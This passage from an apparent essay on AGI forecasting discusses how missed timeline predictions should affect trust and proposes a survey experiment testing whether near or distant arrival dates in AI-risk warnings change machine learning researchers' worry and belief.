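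Late dates can be wrong too. Lifland's median forecast in 2021 was 2060, and a year later he wrote that he had "badly underestimated" progress on two tests of AI ability. If a government planned around 2060 and AGI arrived in 2030, the mistake would matter far more than the embarrassment of an early forecast failing in 2028. This is a strong argument for mentioning early dates, but not for presenting one as the expected date.

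Forecasters can also reduce the damage from a missed date by making predictions that people can check before that date arrives. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives a similar forecast by Anthropic only about a 6% chance of coming true. It gives the company some credit for making the forecast, but says a more precise one with intermediate predictions would have been better. *AI 2027* did include intermediate predictions, so anyone following the grades could see by early 2026 that events were running behind the scenario.

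### What a missed forecast should do to trust

If a forecaster gives a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2028 and it hasn't arrived by then, the miss is weak evidence against her, because a forecaster whose 50% forecasts are reliable should miss half the time. A reader who took the forecast as a promise will still think she was wrong.

To put numbers on this, suppose the reader began by giving equal chances to two possibilities. Either the forecaster is reliable, so that half of her 50% forecasts come true, or she is an alarmist, and only 10% of them do. A reliable forecaster would miss with probability 0.5 and an alarmist with probability 0.9. By Bayes' rule, the chance that she is reliable after a miss is:

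(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.36

The reader's trust should therefore fall from 50% to 36%. If AGI had arrived on time, it should have risen to 83%.

Now suppose the reader remembers the forecast as near-certain, say 95%. She will think that a reliable forecaster would miss only 5% of the time, and the calculation becomes:

(0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.05

Because she misread the forecast, her trust fell to 5% instead of 36%. A drop that large would be fair if the forecaster had claimed near-certainty. Ord quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, saying in February 2025 that AI resembling "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" would almost certainly arrive by 2030. If it doesn't, readers should hold that against Amodei much more than they would hold an uneventful 2028 against someone who gave even odds.

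Several misses would count for more than one, but only if they were independent. Three independent misses on forecasts made at 50% would lower the reader's trust from 50% to about 15%. But if three forecasters relied on the same trend and expected AGI by 2028, its failure to arrive by then would count more like one miss than three.

The missed date is also weak evidence that the danger has passed. Ord calculates that Kokotajlo's distribution implies a 28% chance of transformative AI during the current US presidential term, which ends in January 2029, and 35% during the next one. If the current term ends without it, 72% of the probability remains, and the chance for the next term rises to 35/72, or about 49%. A reader who trusts Kokotajlo less by then has reason to lower that estimate, but not to zero.

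### Do missed dates really destroy trust?

The calculation shows how a careful reader should respond to a missed date, but real readers may be much harsher or barely notice. Ord's warning about lost credibility is a prediction, and he cites no measurements of the effect. The warning is plausible, especially since newspapers reported a change in the authors' forecasts even before 2027 began.

The experiments on persuasion are only indirect evidence. In Huang and colleagues' prison-sentence study, people thought less of the judge because of a claim they had just read, not because a forecast had failed. Kohl and Stenhouse's article refuting the 12-year climate deadline is closer to this case, but the deadline had not passed, and readers may forgive a disputed forecast more easily than a failed one.

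So far, Kokotajlo, the lead author, has not obviously lost his audience. According to the AI Futures Project, he testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, eight months after the headlines about his delayed timeline. But one invitation to testify is weak evidence about the public's trust, and 2027 is not over yet.

We also don't know how much stating uncertainty protects a forecaster. In the example above, it makes the difference between 36% and 5%, if the reader notices and remembers the probability. Researchers could test this by telling one group that a forecaster had given a failed prediction a 50% chance and another group that she had sounded certain, then asking both how much they trust her and how worried they are about AI. Trust and worry need separate questions because a reader could stop trusting Kokotajlo and still fear AI.

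Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has forecast what will happen if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, without government intervention, for example, slowing it down. This is a sensible way to forecast technology, but it may create another difficulty because it makes a missed date harder to judge. If AGI has not arrived by 2030 and governments have intervened, the forecast may have been right, but sceptics could reasonably see the condition as an excuse.

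### Giving readers a range

Ord thinks people should adopt "broad" timelines instead of choosing between short and long ones. His median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years away. He argues that experts disagree too much for anyone to justify a narrow range, and that many experts have wide ranges themselves.

A single number hides how uncertain the forecaster is. Ord thinks almost everyone would understand "4 years" as between three and five, even if the forecaster meant that AGI might come next year or after 2050. Readers then treat the named year as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining". A range also shows that people who seem to disagree may actually agree. If one person says that AI might transform the world within a few years, and another says that it will more likely take 10 to 20, both are right according to Ord's own forecast.

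Planning for the whole range of possible arrival dates is different from planning for the middle of it. Ord wants governments to prepare more for an early arrival than its probability alone would justify, because that is when they will be least ready. But he thinks people already working on AI risk may be neglecting projects that take longer. If a book needs five years to have an effect and there is a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI before then, the book keeps about 80% of its expected value. Some people who accept a wide range still disagree with him about longer projects, because they think an early arrival would be more dangerous and that work done now would help most if it happened.

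A range can also weaken a warning. Ord expects some government ministers to pick whichever part of a wide range suits them, or to wait for the uncertainty to clear, which may happen too late. Other readers may find "3 to 100 years" too vague to worry about. Under the urgency hypothesis, mentioning only the near end would frighten these readers more, but under the disbelief hypothesis, including the far end might help sceptics take the warning seriously.

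A writer can make a range more concrete by giving the chance at each end. Ord's breakdown of Kokotajlo's distribution gives a 28% chance of transformative AI before January 2029 and a 24% chance that it arrives after January 2037. A reader can see from those two numbers that she may have very little time, and she would find it much harder to claim in 2029 that the forecaster had promised anything.

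## A design for testing near and distant dates on machine learning researchers

Menon and Zhang varied the date in a warning but surveyed the general public. Field gave machine learning researchers a text set in the near future, but it also differed from the other texts in author, style and argument. An experiment could improve on both by giving researchers the same short warning with different dates. The design below is a proposal with draft wording.

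### Four versions of one warning

All participants would read these two sentences: "AI that outperforms skilled professionals at almost all non-physical work may be very hard to control. If people lost control of it, the result could be as bad as human extinction." The third sentence would depend on the treatment arm:

| Arm | Third sentence |
|---|---|
| No date | Some forecasters expect AI like this to be built. |
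| Near date | Some forecasters expect AI like this around 2030. |
| Distant date | Some forecasters expect AI like this around 2060. |
| Range | Some forecasters expect AI like this around 2030, others around 2060. |

The harm, tone and type of source are the same in every version of the warning, and the versions differ in length by only a few words. People in the no-date arm also read the warning, whereas Menon and Zhang's control group may have read nothing.

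All of these sentences can cite real forecasts. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was about mid-2029 in spring 2026, while the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave it an even chance of arriving by about 2057. The two forecasts define AGI slightly differently, so the experimenters should first ask both forecasters who expect AGI soon and those who expect it much later for dates that fit the definition in the text. Each version is true but incomplete, so participants should see the full range of forecasts at the end.

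The range version describes disagreement among forecasters. A single forecaster's wide range, such as Ord's 3 to 100 years, might affect readers differently, and testing that would require another experimental arm.

After reading, participants would rate their worry from 0 to 100, estimate the chance that AI will ever cause a catastrophe, say how believable they find the forecast, and say when they themselves expect such AI. The catastrophe question should have no cutoff date, since one would lower the estimates of people who believe the 2060 forecast. Experimenters could also measure behaviour by letting participants donate part of their payment to an AI safety charity.

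### What readers infer from a date

Changing the year may also change what readers believe about things other than timing. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, explain why this matters. (Zhang later ran the 2024 experiment with Menon.) Two versions of a text are information equivalent if they leave every reader with the same background beliefs:

B(near) = B(distant)

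Here B stands for what a reader believes about everything except the factor under study, in this case the arrival date.

Dafoe and colleagues showed how easily a small change in wording breaks this condition. They asked 3,080 Americans about a country that was developing nuclear weapons, and varied whether the text called it a democracy. In the most basic version, people who read that it was a democracy were more likely to think it was rich, mostly white, mostly Christian and allied with the United States. The text mentioned none of these things, but any of them could affect support for attacking the country.

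A researcher who reads "2030" might decide that the forecasters work for AI companies that want to impress investors. She might take 2030 as a sign that such AI is almost certain to be built, and 2060 as a sign that it may never be. She might also picture a scaled-up chatbot in 2030 and something nobody has invented yet in 2060. Each of these inferences could change how worried she is without making the danger feel any closer.

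Random assignment is enough to find out which year worries readers more, but testing whether nearness itself worries them also requires information equivalence.

Experimenters can check for unwanted inferences with placebo tests, which are questions about beliefs that should be the same in every arm. They could ask whether the forecasters work for an AI company, how careful the forecasters are, how likely such AI is ever to exist, and whether it would use the same methods as today's language models. If the answers in the 2030 and 2060 arms differ by more than chance would explain, readers have inferred more than a date. Asking how likely such AI is to escape control would be a poor placebo test, because an earlier arrival could leave less time for safety research, so a difference in the answers might be part of the effect of nearness.

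Dafoe and colleagues also tried three ways of preventing such inferences. Telling people that the situation was general, not about a specific country, made little difference. Adding details about the country reduced inferences about those details and closely related ones, but not about other features. In the AI warning, naming the forecasters' employers would keep readers from guessing about the employers, but not about what methods the AI uses. Some details could also prompt new inferences. If readers were told that the AI of 2060 would work like today's language models, they might wonder why it took so long and imagine a ban or a war.

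The third method worked best. It put a chance event into the story, so that whether the country was still a democracy depended on whether its president had survived a shooting. A study of AI timelines could similarly tell participants, truthfully, that a computer had picked their forecast at random from a list of published ones, which would give them less reason to infer anything from the choice of year.

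But participants would also need to know how many early and late forecasts were on the list. In another experiment Dafoe and colleagues describe, a lottery for childcare places did not remove all the unwanted inferences, possibly because winners assumed that their employer had offered more places. Real warnings also don't come with a random draw, so this version would suit a follow-up study better than the main one.

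If a placebo test finds a difference, the experimenters can still work out which way it probably biases the result. For example, readers of the 2030 version might think the forecasters are less careful. That distrust would probably make them less worried, so the measured effect of the near date would understate the effect of nearness itself.

### Adding evidence from current systems

Researchers who doubt early dates often point to what current systems cannot do. To test whether this objection is why they find 2030 hard to believe, half the people in each arm would also read: "In a 2026 test by the nonprofit METR, an AI model had an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a skilled person about three hours." The other half would read a sentence of the same length about an irrelevant topic, such as attendance at AI conferences.

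The METR sentence might make the warning more believable whatever its date. But if researchers doubt 2030 because of current AI's limits, the sentence should help the near date more. For example, if it raised the believability of 2030 from 30 to 42 out of 100, and that of 2060 from 60 to 64, the near date would gain 12 points and the distant date 4, a difference of 8 points.

Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2018) recommend this general approach in *Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments*. Experimenters provide or withhold information about a suspected cause to learn how an effect arises. The approach relies on the added information changing only the belief in question, but a METR result might also make the writer seem better informed. The placebo question about the forecasters' carefulness would partly detect this.

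Even if the evidence made no difference, researchers' doubts could still be related to current limits. Many researchers may already know the METR results. Others may have a different limit in mind. For example, a researcher who thinks AI can't come up with original ideas has no reason to change her mind because it can finish a three-hour programming task.

### Asking for researchers' own timelines in advance

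The experimenters should ask for each researcher's own timeline before showing anyone a date, because reading the date could change the answer. They could then group participants by timeline and randomly assign the versions within each group, which would let them compare the versions among researchers with similar timelines.

When the question comes immediately before the warning, however, someone who has just typed "2070" will notice at once that 2030 is forty years earlier, and may dismiss that date more firmly than she would in a magazine article. *Priming Bias Versus Post-Treatment Bias in Experimental Designs* (Blackwell, Brown and colleagues, 2025) analyses this trade-off and shows that, without further assumptions, neither asking first nor asking afterwards is enough to determine even which group the treatment affects more.

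In practice the damage may be small. Blackwell and colleagues cite work by Sheagley and Clifford, who found similar effects in several experiments whether participants answered the background questions just before the treatment or in an earlier survey. But they also cite evidence that some priming effects last for weeks, so it would be safest to ask for timelines in a separate survey a month or two before the experiment. That survey could leave out the timeline question for a randomly chosen fifth of participants. Comparing them with the rest would show whether asking the question had greatly changed how people reacted to the dates.

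Everyone should get the same timeline question, since asking for years instead of probabilities moved AI Impacts' average forecast by 17 years.

### Why not compare only the people who believed the date?

Comparing only the researchers who found their version plausible would remove disbelief, but the groups would then differ in more than the date.

In this invented example, the date has no effect on anyone's worry. Each arm has 100 researchers. Forty expect AGI soon and have a worry score of 60, and the other 60 expect it late and have a worry score of 30.

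| | 2030 version | 2060 version |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AGI soon and find the date plausible | 32 of 40 | 12 of 40 |
| Expect AGI late and find the date plausible | 6 of 60 | 48 of 60 |
| Average worry of those who find it plausible | 55 | 36 |
| Average worry of the whole arm | 42 | 42 |

Comparing only the believers makes the near date look 19 points more worrying, entirely because most people who believe the 2030 date were already worried.

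Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2021) demonstrate the problem with real data in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*. They described a Colorado judge to participants and told some of them that Donald Trump had named her as a possible Supreme Court nominee. Among the 1,182 people who answered the main question, this information lowered support for keeping her in office by 0.21 points on a four-point scale. Participants then rated the judge's politics. The information seemed to raise support by 0.26 points among those who placed her politics close to their own, and to lower it by 0.46 points among the others.

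Neither figure reliably estimates the endorsement's effect. The endorsement made the judge seem more conservative, so the people who felt close to her after reading about it were more conservative than those who felt close to her without reading about it.

Adjusting for plausibility in a statistical model causes the same kind of bias, and removing people who forget the date they read can too. The California study of temporal distance excluded students who got the date wrong, which is another reason for caution about its relatively large effect. Montgomery and colleagues reviewed 75 articles with experiments, published in three leading political science journals from 2012 to 2014, and found that 35 had made a mistake of this kind.

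The proposed experiment should therefore treat plausibility as an outcome. Experimenters can compare it across the full arms or within the timeline groups they formed in advance. If they want to exclude inattentive participants, they should test attention before anyone sees the warning.

Researchers can also validly estimate the effect of believing an earlier date by dividing the difference in worry between the two arms by the difference in expected dates. If people in the 2030 arm expect AGI 4 years sooner on average than people in the 2060 arm, and their worry is 2 points higher, the estimate is half a point of worry per year for the people whose expectations the text changed. This calculation requires information equivalence and assumes that the near date doesn't push anyone's forecast later. It also becomes unreliable if the dates hardly change expectations, as happened with Menon and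 Zhang's participants.

### How many researchers the experiment would need

For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of d between two arms, at the usual 5% threshold, the number of people needed in each arm is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Detecting an effect of d = 0.2 would require about 400 people per arm, or roughly 1,600 across four arms. Detecting an effect of d = 0.1 would require about 1,600 per arm, or roughly 6,400 in total.

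Answers from the first survey can make the experiment more sensitive. If it asks how worried people are about AI, and those answers have a correlation of r with worry after the warning, adjusting for them multiplies the required sample by 1 − r². With r = 0.7, a guess, the experiment would need only about half as many people. The table shows what 2,778 participants, as many as AI Impacts had in 2023, could detect:

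| Comparison | People per group | Detectable d | Detectable d if r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near and distant dates, in an experiment with only those two arms | 1,389 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Any two of the four arms | 694 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Whether the evidence changes the near–distant difference | 347 in each of four groups | 0.30 | 0.21 |

The last row also applies to testing whether the dates affect people with short and long timelines differently, if the two groups are equally large. Such tests need far more people because they compare two differences, each with its own sampling error. A team that cared most about the evidence could drop the no-date and range arms, which would lower 0.30 to 0.21 even without the earlier answers.

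The experiment would probably detect a difference in plausibility, since many researchers have firm reasons for doubting early dates. A difference in worry would be harder to detect. Menon and Zhang could reliably detect a d of about 0.16 and did not report a difference in worry between their dates, so the true effect may well be smaller than that. If machine learning researchers react similarly, only the two-arm version would have a good chance of finding an effect that small.

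### Recruitment, response bias and cost

AI Impacts' 2023 survey shows how hard recruitment would be. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the team collected 20,066 email addresses from publications and elsewhere, of which 18,459 worked. They first offered $50 to one small random group and nothing to another. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so they offered everyone $50. They also sent at least four reminders, but only 15% took part. Getting 6,400 participants from the same list would take a response rate of about 35%, which isn't realistic.

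If the response rate were about 10%, as in the fourth AI Impacts survey, the list would yield about 1,850 people, and the smallest difference that four arms could reliably detect would rise to d = 0.18. Some people would also skip the second survey. If 2,778 researchers answered the first survey and 80% of them returned for the second, payments of $50 per survey would cost about $250,000 before staff and fees. Asking everything in one session would save almost half of that, but at the risk of more priming. Using AI Impacts' next survey as the first wave might be cheaper still, if its participants agreed to further contact.

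The researchers who respond will not be typical of the field. AI Impacts compared samples of respondents and nonrespondents, and found that industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents and women 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as researchers in general. Random assignment would still make the arms comparable, but the average effect among respondents could differ from the effect on the whole field. Researchers at the leading AI companies often expect fast progress, so having too few of them would probably make 2030 seem less believable than it is to the field as a whole. The experimenters could invite more people from industry or give their answers more weight.

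AI Impacts described its topic to potential participants only as "the future of AI progress", and this experiment should be equally vague.

Experimenters should also watch for people who stop reading partway through. If the 2030 date annoys sceptics so much that they close the survey, those who remain in that arm will be more worried than average, which is the same problem as comparing people who already believe in different dates. Putting the worry question directly after the warning would help. Many participants also share an office or write papers together, and two colleagues who compared texts would soon discover the experiment. Sending all the invitations at once and closing the survey after a week or two would limit this.

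### Four possible results

These are four ways in which the near-date arm could compare with the distant-date arm:

| Plausibility of 2030 compared with 2060 | Worry in the 2030 arm compared with the 2060 arm | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| About the same | Higher | A near date creates urgency, and disbelief is not much of an obstacle |
| Lower | Lower | Disbelief outweighs any urgency |
| Lower | Higher | Urgency outweighs disbelief |
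| Lower | About the same | The two effects cancel out, or the date hardly matters |

If researchers found 2030 as plausible as 2060 and more worrying, writers who honestly expect AGI soon would have little reason to hide that from them. The placebo tests would matter most in this case, because the early date might worry readers more only by making them think AGI was certain to be built.

Lower plausibility and lower worry together would support the disbelief hypothesis, but the two averages can't prove that disbelief caused the drop in worry. The METR sentence is a stronger test because the experimenters assign it at random. If it makes 2030 more believable and narrows the gap in worry, doubts about current systems are probably part of the cause.

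If researchers found the near date less plausible but more worrying, their answers about when they expect such AI would help explain why. The near date might have badly frightened a few researchers who believed it, or it might have moved many researchers' estimates part of the way towards 2030.

If worry is about the same in both arms, comparing the timeline groups could show whether the two effects are cancelling out. If the near date worries researchers with short timelines more than the distant date does, and worries those with long timelines less, a writer should choose a date with a particular audience in mind. If neither group reacts, the date probably doesn't matter much. The experimenters couldn't rule out a small effect, because with 694 people per arm the 95% interval would still extend about 0.1 standard deviations on either side of zero.
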